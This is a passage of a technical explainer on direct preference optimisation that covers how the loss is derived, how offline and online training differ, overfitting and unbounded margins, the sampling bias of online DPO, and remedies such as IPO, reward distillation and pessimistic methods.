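# Overfitting in offline DPO and biased sampling in online DPO

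## How DPO learns from comparisons, and what offline and online mean

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model, or another generative model, on comparisons between pairs of outputs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, to people's comparisons, and then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on the comparisons with a classification loss.

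In the original, offline form of DPO, the comparisons come from a dataset collected before training. In the online form, the model writes new responses during training and an annotator compares them. Offline DPO can overfit, meaning that it fits its fixed pairs in ways that do not carry over to other responses. Online DPO samples with a bias toward responses the model already tends to give, so it learns mostly about those. *SoPo* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, December 2024), a paper on generating human movement from written descriptions, first framed these two failures as a pair.

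### From one comparison to a loss

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its method with a prompt that asks for recommended places to visit in Paris. One response recommends Notre-Dame, and the other advises the reader to avoid Paris and plan a trip to the French countryside. If the annotator, who may be a person or a program, prefers the first, the two responses form a preference pair in which the first is labelled chosen and the second rejected. The label records only which response the annotator preferred, without a score or reasons.

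To learn from such labels, DPO needs an assumption about where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance of preferring one response depend only on the difference between two scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 about 95 per cent. This is a strong assumption because it rules out, for instance, circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

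RLHF estimates the scores from the comparisons and then looks for the policy $\pi$ (the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt) that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the model before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy is from the reference. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's responses, and it is zero when the two policies are the same. The penalty is included because the estimated scores are accurate only near the responses used to estimate them, and because without it the policy could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference.

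This problem has an exact solution. Writing out the KL term and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right].$$

Now define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

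The quantity to minimise then equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is the reference policy with the probability of each response multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

The trouble is the rescaling. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ strings of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum by turning the formula around, so that it expresses the score in terms of the optimal policy:

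$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big].$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Both scores contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a preference that contains two policies and no reward model. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown $\pi^*$, ask for the parameters $\theta$ that make the observed labels most likely, and the result is the DPO loss:

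$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\, m_\theta)\big], \qquad m_\theta = h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l), \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)},$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $h_\theta(y)$ is the change in a response's log-probability from the reference policy to the trained one. The quantity $m_\theta$ is the margin: how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than of the rejected one, relative to the reference policy.

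The change of variables loses no generality. Two score functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each set of functions that are equivalent in this way has exactly one member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, provided the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability. A DPO-trained model is also a reward model in the sense that it defines this expression, which they call the implicit reward.

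Rafailov and colleagues use $\beta = 0.1$ by default, as do Guo and colleagues for DPO. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the Notre-Dame answer and halved that of the countryside answer. The margin is $\log 4$, about 1.39, and the predicted preference is $\sigma(0.139)$, or 53 per cent. For a prediction of 90 per cent, the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's must grow by a factor of $9^{10}$, roughly 3.5 billion. Such a large factor is plausible because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so for two answers of 100 tokens, a relative gain of about 25 per cent per token is enough. Still, ordinary settings of $\beta$ allow the model to move very far from the reference.

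### What one update does

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta\, m_\theta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big)\Big].$$

Training steps against the gradient, so each pair pushes the log-probability of its chosen response up and that of its rejected response down. The factor in front, $\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$, sets the strength of the push and equals the probability of the wrong order under the current implicit reward. At the start, the policy is the same as the reference policy, so every margin is zero and every pair has weight one half. A pair that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin has a weight near zero, though never exactly zero, and a pair in the wrong order has a weight closer to one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could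 make the language model degenerate.

The DPO gradient for a pair has terms only for the two responses in it. The probabilities of other responses also change, because the network uses the same parameters for all responses and probabilities must sum to one, but no label indicates how they should change.

### Three distributions that are easy to confuse

The policy $\pi_\theta$ and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ both appear explicitly in the loss. The loss also depends on the sampling distribution $\mu$, which produces the compared responses, but only through the average over pairs. The margin measures the policy's movement relative to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\mu$ determines which responses are compared during training.

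The reference policy and the model that generated the responses are easy to confuse because they are the same in the original DPO recipe. Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling both responses from the reference policy, collecting human labels, and then training. They add that in practice people would rather reuse a public dataset, whose responses may come from another model. If that model is available, it can serve as the reference policy. If not, they first train a reference policy to imitate the chosen responses, which reduces the mismatch but doesn't eliminate it.

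Guo and colleagues split the mismatch into two parts. The dataset may differ from the starting model, and the policy then drifts away from that model during training. Imitating the dataset before DPO addresses the initial gap but not the drift. Tracking the drift requires a sampling distribution that changes with the policy.

### Offline, online and the ground between

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines offline learning as training on preference pairs collected in advance, and online learning as training on newly generated data. It treats active learning separately, as a method in which the algorithm selects the most informative pairs and requests labels only for those. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) calls an online method on-policy when the policy being optimised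 also generates the data, and off-policy when a different policy does.

So "online" is about when the judgement arrives and "on-policy" is about where the text comes from, and in principle they can come apart: an annotator could compare another model's responses during training. Online DPO in the usual sense is both. Its loop, adapted from the algorithm that Guo and colleagues give, is short:

```
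policy    <- starting model
reference <- starting model            # usually stays fixed
for each training step:
    x <- a prompt from the prompt set
    y1, y2 <- two responses sampled from policy, given x
    chosen, rejected <- annotator's comparison of y1 and y2
    m <- margin of chosen over rejected, relative to reference
    take one gradient step on  -log sigma(beta * m),
        treating chosen and rejected as fixed text
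```

In the online setting, the parameters affect the loss both through the margin and through which responses are compared. Guo and colleagues differentiate only the margin and block the gradient through the sampling and labelling. Each step therefore uses the same formula as offline DPO and does not account for how a change in the policy will alter later pairs.

"Semi-online" training falls between these two extremes, but the term has two unrelated meanings. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) use it for a schedule in which a copy of the policy generates the responses and takes on the policy's current parameters after every $s$ updates. Training is online when $s = 1$ and offline when $s = \infty$, where the copy never changes and all responses come from the starting model. They also test values of 5, 10 and 100. Updating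 the copy less often helps because a frozen copy can generate many responses in parallel. Tan and colleagues use the term for training on pairs in which the chosen response comes from a fixed dataset and the rejected one from the current policy.

| Setting | Where the compared responses come from | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, original recipe | The reference policy, before training | Starting model |
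| Offline DPO on a public dataset | Often another model | Starting model, sometimes after imitating the chosen responses |
| Semi-online, periodic refresh (Lanchantin and colleagues) | A copy of the policy, refreshed every $s$ updates | Fixed, or refreshed with the copy |
| Semi-online, mixed pairs (Tan and colleagues) | Chosen: fixed dataset. Rejected: current policy | Usually fixed |
| Online DPO | The current policy | Usually fixed |

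### Where the labels come from

New responses need new labels, and Guo and colleagues call it prohibitively expensive to have people compare thousands of new texts during a training run. They use a second language model as the annotator instead. In their experiments, a large version of Google's PaLM 2 compares responses written by a much smaller one. It judges each pair in both orders so that a bias toward whichever response comes first averages out.

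A reward model is the common alternative. Lanchantin and colleagues use one to score several responses to each prompt, then pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest. For mathematics problems they don't need a reward model, because a program can check the final answer against a known solution. They use a random correct response as the chosen one and a random incorrect response as the rejected one, and in that step they skip prompts whose responses are all correct or all incorrect. *SAIL* (2026), a paper on image generators, cites several methods in which the policy labels its own outputs, using the DPO model's implicit reward instead of an outside annotator.

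The choice among these sources matters. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, start from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory under which processing a dataset cannot add information about whatever produced it. Fitting a reward model to the old pairs is one form of such processing. When the model labels the policy's new responses, it extrapolates from judgements that people had already made, and may lose some of the information in them. For this reason, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) classifies training on fresh samples with a learned reward model as a form of offline reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues add the practical concern that the reward model learned from one distribution of responses and now has to judge another.

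Swamy and colleagues prove this point under three assumptions: the reward model and the policy can express the same set of score functions, optimisation is perfect, and the policy class contains the solution. Fitting a reward model and optimising against it then gives the same policy as running DPO on the original pairs, however many pairs there are and whatever they cover. In practice, the online methods still tend to perform better. Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that learning to judge a response is often simpler than learning to write one, so training a reward model first makes the search for a policy easier.

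New judgements add information about preferences when they draw on something beyond the old pairs. Such judgements of new responses can come from a person, a separate language model, or a reward model with a larger training set of its own. A label from either kind of model directly reflects that model's preference, and represents people's preferences only as far as the two agree. A policy that grades itself using only its implicit reward adds no new judgement.

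### The case in which sampling does not matter

Given all this attention to where pairs come from, it may be surprising that under ideal conditions it makes no difference. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove it for a prompt with a finite list of possible responses. Let $P_{ij}$ be the true probability that annotators prefer response $i$ to response $j$. Draw both members of every pair independently from a sampling distribution $\mu$ that gives each response some probability, collect unlimited pairs, and let the policy assign any probabilities whatever to the responses. The DPO loss then has a single minimum. If $Q_{ij}$ is the preference probability that the trained policy implies through its margins, the minimum satisfies, for every response $k$,

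$$\sum_i \mu_i\,(P_{ik} - Q_{ik}) = 0.$$

In words, the policy correctly predicts each response's average win rate against opponents drawn from $\mu$. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, there are scores that make $Q$ equal to $P$ in every entry. All the bracketed terms are then zero regardless of the weights $\mu_i$, so any sampling distribution with full support leads to the same policy.

If preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, the result of DPO depends on $\mu$. No set of scores can make every bracket zero, so the errors have to cancel on average, and $\mu$ determines which errors cancel against which. In the circle of tastes, annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each four times out of five, and the reference policy here gives all three the same probability. Under uniform sampling, DPO leaves the three equal. If nearly all the pairs compare B with C, DPO ranks B first,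 A second and C last, even though annotators prefer A to B. More data of the same kind will not change this ranking. Chen and colleagues regard this as the normal situation, because they think real preferences almost never follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

The other conditions also fail in practice. A network cannot set the probability of each response freely, because its parameters are shared, and data are always limited. Under the proposition, a response that turns up once in a billion draws counts as included, but it will almost certainly be missing from a dataset of 100,000 pairs. A more useful measure is coverage, which is how well the sampling distribution represents the responses that a good policy would give. The amount of data a method needs depends heavily on coverage.

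Tan and colleagues pair overfitting in offline DPO with biased sampling in online DPO, and give a theorem about the gradient for each. Both failures are departures from the ideal case, and both terms have several meanings. "Overfitting" can mean that margins on the training pairs grow to extremes, or that the policy moves probability onto responses whose quality the pairs don't determine. Guo and colleagues use the word for an observable effect, a fall in response quality as training continues. This overlaps with over-optimisation, the loss of true quality as the policy moves further from the reference.

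"Biased sampling" also has more than one meaning. Tan and colleagues use it to mean that good responses the policy rarely generates seldom appear in a pair, and that the responses that do appear are often close in quality, so a good one may be labeled as rejected. Chen and colleagues study a slower effect, in which each round's policy supplies the responses, and sometimes the reference policy, for the next round, and small biases can accumulate.

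## Mathematical results on fixed data and why the offline loss permits bad policies

The form of DPO's loss allows training on a fixed dataset to go wrong in two separate ways. The margin on a training pair can grow without limit, because the loss treats a pair with a single label as a unanimous preference. The loss also does not determine how much probability the policy gives to responses that nobody compared. Some remedies limit the margin but leave the probability of uncompared responses unconstrained.

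### Margins without a limit

Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B four times out of five. If they label this pair many times, its average DPO loss is

$$-0.8\,\log\sigma(\beta m) \;-\; 0.2\,\log\sigma(-\beta m).$$

The loss is lowest where $\sigma(\beta m) = 0.8$, which is a margin of 13.9 at $\beta = 0.1$. A larger margin would raise the loss, because the loss on the one label in five that favours B would increase by more than the loss on the other four would decrease.

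Most datasets have only one label for each pair. If it favours A, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, which falls as the margin increases and approaches zero only as the margin goes to infinity. If the label favours B, as it will one time in five, minimising the loss drives the margin towards minus infinity. A few extra labels often don't prevent this, because three labels on this pair all agree 52 per cent of the time.

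Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, traced overfitting in DPO to the Bradley-Terry model, under which a preference of exactly 100 per cent requires an infinite gap between two scores. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score, so an infinite gap sends the rejected response's probability to zero whatever the value of $\beta$. For a preference below 100 per cent, the penalty strength $\beta$ determines how large a log-ratio margin the policy needs between the two responses. A predicted preference of 99 per cent takes a margin of 46 at $\beta = 0.1$ and of 4.6 at $\beta = 1$, but the loss keeps falling as the margin grows past these values.

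Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. If no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each response, then every global minimum of the DPO loss has an infinite margin on every training pair, for any positive $\beta$. They argue that these assumptions are closer to practice than they look, because a policy may have billions of parameters and the dataset may have only one or a few labels per pair.

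RLHF starts from the same labels, and a reward model with no restrictions would also fit them with infinite scores. Real reward models give finite scores, and developers can add regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its data. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Azar and colleagues objected to DPO partly because dropping the reward model removes an important source of regularisation.

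### IPO's finite target

Azar and colleagues' own remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces unbounded scores with win rates. Let $w(y)$ be the chance that annotators prefer $y$ to an opponent drawn from a fixed distribution $\mu$. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) takes the reference policy as the opponent. IPO looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[w(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

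This is the RLHF problem with $w$ in place of the reward. As in DPO's derivation, the normalising constant cancels, and the optimal margin between any two responses is

$$m(y_1,y_2) = \frac{w(y_1)-w(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so this margin can never exceed $1/\beta$. The win rates are unknown, so one cannot train the policy by ordinary regression on their differences, but one can use a preference label instead. Let $I$ be 1 if $y_1$ wins and 0 if it loses. The margin has the form $g(y_1) - g(y_2)$, with $g = \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and averaging $g(y_1)\,I$ over opponents gives $g(y_1)\,w(y_1)$. When both responses are drawn independently from $\mu$, the squared error against $I/\beta$ therefore differs from the squared error against the true target only by an amount that does not depend on the policy.

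Each comparison enters this regression in both orders. With the chosen response first, the margin is $m$ and the target is $1/\beta$. With the rejected response first, the margin is $-m$ and the target is zero. The average of the two squared errors is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(m-\tfrac1\beta\big)^2 + m^2\Big] = \Big(m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{4\beta^2}.$$

The last term is constant, which leaves the IPO loss for the pair, $\big(m - 1/(2\beta)\big)^2$. This loss is smallest when the margin is $1/(2\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, so the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's should grow by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, and then stop.

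This stops the margin from growing without bound. A larger $\beta$ gives a smaller target margin, so the penalty strength again determines where training ends as well as how fast it gets there. If a fraction $p$ of repeated labels favour A, the best margin is $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$, which is 3 when four in five labels favour A and $\beta = 0.1$. A single label favouring A gives 5, which overstates the preference by a bounded amount. Winata and colleagues point out that the derivation does not use the Bradley-Terry model, and they mention a small synthetic test by Azar and colleagues in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

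Because IPO's target is fixed, a policy with zero loss can still give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that this happens when the reference policy makes the rejected response more than $e^{1/(2\beta)}$ times as probable as the chosen one. At $\beta = 0.1$ this threshold is again 148, which two 100-token responses reach if their probabilities differ by an average of about 5 per cent per token.

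### A response that nobody compared

Take a prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The dataset contains one comparison, in which A beat B, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Consider two policies that training might produce:

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0 |
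| A-heavy | 0.8 | 0.0000008 | about 0.2 | 0.224 | 0.55 |
| C-heavy | 0.01 | 0.00000001 | about 0.99 | 0.224 | 1.55 |

Both trained policies make A a million times as probable as B, while the reference policy made them equally probable. The margin is therefore $\log 10^6$, or 13.8, in both cases, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(1.38) = 0.224$. But the C-heavy policy almost always produces C, which no annotator has judged. It produces A, the winner of the only comparison, 1% of the time, down from 40% under the reference policy.

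*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2023) gives the general reason the offline loss permits bad policies. Multiplying the policy's probabilities for both compared responses by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged, because the factor cancels in the margin. Responses outside the pair must then lose or gain the corresponding probability. The KL penalty in the RLHF problem would differ between the original and changed policies, since it covers every response the policy gives. DPO's derivation uses that penalty, but the final loss has no separate KL term.

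The C-heavy and A-heavy policies both imply plausible preferences between C and A. Under the C-heavy policy, DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is only 0.53 higher for C than for A, which corresponds to a 63 per cent chance that annotators would prefer C. The A-heavy policy implies a 48 per cent chance. With $\beta = 0.1$, this difference is enough to raise C from a fifth of all responses to nearly all of them. One more comparison, in which A beat C, would separate the policies, because its loss is 0.66 under the A-heavy policy and 0.99 under the C-heavy one.

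IPO has the same gap. In this example its loss is zero whenever A is 148 times as probable as B. The policies (0.8, 0.0054, 0.195) and (0.01, 0.00007, 0.99) both meet this condition to within rounding. Jiang and colleagues make the point in general terms, and Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove it with three responses. Their reference policy gives the responses probabilities of one half, one half and zero, so every comparison involves the first two. If annotators prefer the first with probability $p$, then even with unlimited labels the IPO loss fixes only the ratio of those two probabilities, at $e^{(2p-1)/(2\beta)}$, and the third response can receive any amount of probability. (Song and colleagues print the exponent as $p/\beta$, which doesn't affect the argument.)

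The reference policy never gives that response, so the KL divergence is infinite and the RLHF objective is minus infinity. A language model gives almost every string some probability, so in practice the divergence would be large instead of infinite. The example with A, B and C doesn't require any zero probabilities, only a response missing from the comparisons.

With this freedom and an unbounded margin, the DPO loss can approach its lower limit even when the chosen responses are very unlikely. Fisch and colleagues show that, under the assumptions of their theorem, the loss approaches this limit whenever the probabilities of all rejected responses go to zero and the chosen ones keep some positive probability. The best solutions therefore include policies that put nearly all their probability on responses outside the dataset. This differs from the usual form of overfitting, in which a model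 reproduces its training examples too closely.

### What SoPo's theorem proves

Tan and colleagues reach overfitting through the gradient of the loss. Their Theorem 1 covers groups of $K$ ranked outputs, of which a preference pair is the case $K = 2$. It uses the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry in which annotators pick the best of the $K$ outputs, then the best of those left, and so on. With $h_\theta = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the policy implies the following probability for the ranking $x^1 \succ \dots \succ x^K$:

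$$p_\theta(x^{1:K}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{\beta h_\theta(x^k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\beta h_\theta(x^j)}}.$$

The theorem equates the gradient of the offline loss with the average gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{gt}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$, where $p_{\text{gt}}$ is the true distribution of rankings. This is a forward KL divergence, which averages over the true distribution rather than the model's.

For a pair, the equality takes one line. If annotators prefer the first response with probability $p$, the expected loss is

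$$-p\log\sigma(\beta m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta m) = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{gt}}\|p_\theta) + H(p),$$

and the entropy $H(p)$ does not depend on the policy, so it vanishes from the gradient. The theorem thus applies to rankings a general fact about maximum likelihood, and it contains nothing specific to overfitting. With plentiful labels and Bradley-Terry preferences, the same equation describes successful learning.

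After the theorem, Tan and colleagues discuss overfitting. They observe that text-to-motion datasets usually have one labelled group for each description, so $p_{\text{gt}}$ puts all its probability on one ranking. The divergence then reduces to $-\log p_\theta(x^{1:K})$, and training keeps widening the gaps inside the group. This argument is sound, and for $K=2$ it is the unbounded margin result in different notation.

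Tan and colleagues go on to argue that, with so few rejected examples, the model learns to avoid particular bad movements and misses many other common ones. This may well be true, but the theorem does not imply it. They describe $p_\theta$ as the text-to-motion model, but it is a distribution over orderings of a given group and depends only on ratios within that group, so it carries no information about movements outside it. Whether training against one bad movement also suppresses similar ones depends on how the network generalises. Tan and colleagues also see an advantage in fixed data, since people labelled the pairs and the gap in quality between chosen and rejected movements is usually large.

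### Remedies and what they assume

Ideally, a guarantee for offline training would depend on how well the data represent one good policy, and not on how well they represent every possible policy. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, measure the first with a single-policy coefficient. For one prompt it is

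$$C^* = \sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the sampling distribution behind the dataset and $\pi^*$ is the policy one hopes to match. The all-policy coefficient is the largest value of the same sum over all policies. Suppose the data contain A with probability 0.4 and C once in a billion draws. For a policy that always answers A, $C^*$ is 2.5. The all-policy coefficient is a billion, because some policy always answers C. Guarantees for ordinary DPO involve the all-policy coefficient, and Song and colleagues' coverage theorems explain why.

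A method needs pessimism to get a guarantee that involves only $C^*$. This means rating a response below its estimated score when there is little evidence for it. Barla and colleagues give the example of two responses, one of which has a slightly higher but much more uncertain estimated reward. DPO and RLHF both favour the more uncertain response because they maximise the estimate as if it were exact.

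**Chi-squared regularisation.** Huang and colleagues (2024) build pessimism into the penalty by using the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, $\sum_y \pi(y)^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - 1$. This divergence grows with the probability ratio, whereas KL grows only with its logarithm. If a policy gives probability one half to a response that has probability one in a million under the reference, that response contributes about 6.6 to the KL divergence and 250,000 to the chi-squared sum. When the reference policy also generated the data, the sum equals the coefficient $C^*$ computed for the trained policy, so the penalty discourages policies that the data cover poorly.

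Barla and colleagues report that the resulting bound on the loss of performance is proportional to $\sqrt{C^*\log|\Pi|/N}$ for $N$ pairs and a class of $|\Pi|$ policies. The bound applies to general classes of policies, including neural networks, if the reference policy generated the data and the class contains the solution. This rate also requires knowing $C^*$; otherwise, $(C^*)^2$ replaces $C^*$ under the root. In practice, the data often come from other models. The responses in UltraFeedback, a common public dataset, come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose probabilities developers of smaller models cannot obtain.

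**Reward distillation.** Fisch and colleagues bring back a separate reward model but keep training offline. Their loss asks the policy's implicit reward to match the model's scores:

$$\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta\,m(y_1,y_2)\big)^2.$$

The reward model gives finite scores, so the target margin is finite and pairs no longer need human labels. They prove that minimising this loss solves the original RLHF problem for any positive $\beta$, with no Bradley-Terry assumption. The proof requires the true reward, a reference policy that gives every response some probability, and training pairs that cover every possible pair of responses. In practice, the reward model is an estimate, and the simplest recipe reuses the responses from the preference dataset. If C is not among them, distillation constrains C's probability no more than DPO does. Adding unlabelled pairs that include C would constrain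 it, but only as accurately as the reward model scores C.

A pessimistic version allows for errors in the reward model. Fisch and colleagues take a set of plausible reward models and maximise the policy's improvement over the reference policy under the least favourable model. This is equivalent to choosing the policy with the lowest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ among those that are optimal for some model in the set. A small set may contain no good reward model, while a very rich one keeps the policy at the reference because any move away from it scores worse under some model in the set.

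In practice they add that divergence as a penalty to both their own loss and plain DPO. It is averaged over the reference policy's responses, so it needs no samples from the policy being trained. It goes to infinity as the probability of any response that the reference gives goes to zero, which keeps every margin finite. It also differs between the two policies in the table, at 4.97 for the A-heavy one and 8.16 for the C-heavy one. Jiang and colleagues had already proposed a similar term, which rewards the policy for giving high probability to the data that trained the reference model.

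Barla and colleagues' method, pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation (PEPO), needs neither the reward model nor the assumption about who wrote the responses. It splits the dataset into $L$ parts and trains a DPO-style model on each. It shifts the loss so that a given win rate requires a smaller margin, and it caps the margin. To combine the models, PEPO puts their probabilities on a common scale, gives each response the lowest of them, and then normalises. A response therefore scores well only if every model gives it a high probability. The normalising sum is too large to compute, but one can draw a response from one model and accept it with a probability that depends on how well the other models agree. Prompts on which the models disagree take more attempts.

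With $\mathcal{X}$ the set of prompts, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of responses and rewards between zero and $R_{\max}$, the shortfall against any policy $\pi^*$ is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*\,e^{R_{\max}}\,|\mathcal{X}|\,|\mathcal{A}|^2}{N}},$$

up to logarithmic factors and powers of $R_{\max}$. A second bound shrinks faster, as $1/(\beta N)$, but uses a stricter form of single-policy coverage. Both hold when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and each prompt and response has its own table entry, with nothing shared between them.

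For language models, there are $10^{470}$ strings of 100 tokens, so the factor $|\mathcal{A}|^2$ makes the bound uninformative. The theorem also sets $L$, the number of models, at about $3.5\log(|\mathcal{X}||\mathcal{A}|^2/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. That is more than 7,500 models for strings of this length, while Barla and colleagues use two or three in their experiments. The theorem therefore supports the mechanism but does not explain the results on real models. In May 2026, Barla and colleagues said their most important open question was how to build a DPO-like method that depends only on $C^*$, works for general policy classes and does not require knowledge of $\pi_{\text{data}}$.

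### Whether training reaches the bad policies

A loss that permits a bad policy need not lead to one. Real training may never approach the minima described above, since networks share parameters across responses and developers stop after a few passes over the data. If each response in the example with A, B and C has its own adjustable log-weight, and plain gradient descent starts from the reference, each step raises A's log-weight, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. When the margin reaches 13.8, the policy is about (0.9995, 0.000001, 0.0005). It has the same loss as the two policies in the table, and it almost always answers A.

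Shared parameters can make that path worse. Fisch and colleagues analyse a bag-of-words model, which scores a text only by how often each word occurs. Suppose the chosen response is "the film was very good" and the rejected one is "the film was very bad". The other words cancel, so training raises the weight of "good" and lowers that of "bad". Because the word probabilities must sum to one, the probability of "good" eventually approaches one and the rest approach zero. The chosen sentence may become more likely at first, but its probability then goes to zero, and the policy ends up repeating "good" five times. Real language models take word order into account and would not fail in exactly this way, but the example shows that gradient descent with shared parameters can drive a policy to text that is absent from the preference data.

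The same kind of sharing can also help. For example, quality might rise steadily with some feature of a response, while annotators compare only responses with low and middling values of that feature. A model that scores responses through this feature will correctly give even higher scores to responses with high values. Song and colleagues simulated a richer case with 100 responses, each described by 16 numbers that determine its true reward. They trained on 10,000 comparisons among 50 of the responses, which did not include the best one. DPO lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the data and raised that of the best response. The 50 responses covered all 16 dimensions, so the comparisons contained the information needed to rank the rest.

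Removing the shared features changed the result. With 500 unrelated responses, half of them absent from the data, DPO raised the average probability of the absent half, although the comparisons contained no information about their quality. So falling probabilities for the chosen responses are not by themselves a sign of failure. Success depends on whether the features that separate chosen from rejected responses also correlate with quality outside the dataset, which the loss on the training pairs does not measure.

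Early stopping is a better remedy for the runaway margin. The weight on a correctly ordered pair shrinks exponentially as its margin grows, so in simple models the margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps and stays finite in any finite run. But the C-heavy policy does not require extreme training. Its loss is 0.224, and it predicts that annotators prefer A to B 80 per cent of the time. If they do, stopping when the predictions are accurate would not rule this policy out.

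Choosing when to stop training is also hard. Developers usually watch the loss on held-out pairs, but if these come from the same source as the training pairs, they leave out the same responses. Barla and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the best held-out loss did not produce the best responses. In Fisch and colleagues' word-count model, the chosen response loses probability fastest when the two responses in a pair are nearly alike, so stopping early enough to protect such pairs leaves the policy undertrained on pairs that differ more.

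### What more data can cure

More data would solve some of these problems but not all. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates three sources of error: too few comparisons, a network too small to express the right scores, and preferences that no scores can represent. The paper measures each by its effect on the excess loss, which is the DPO loss on new pairs minus the lowest loss that any predictor could reach, including one that gives every pair its own probability.

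To measure how far preferences are from any set of scores, they use the log-odds $f(y,y')$ that annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$. If scores determine the preferences, the log-odds are differences between scores and must cancel around any three responses:

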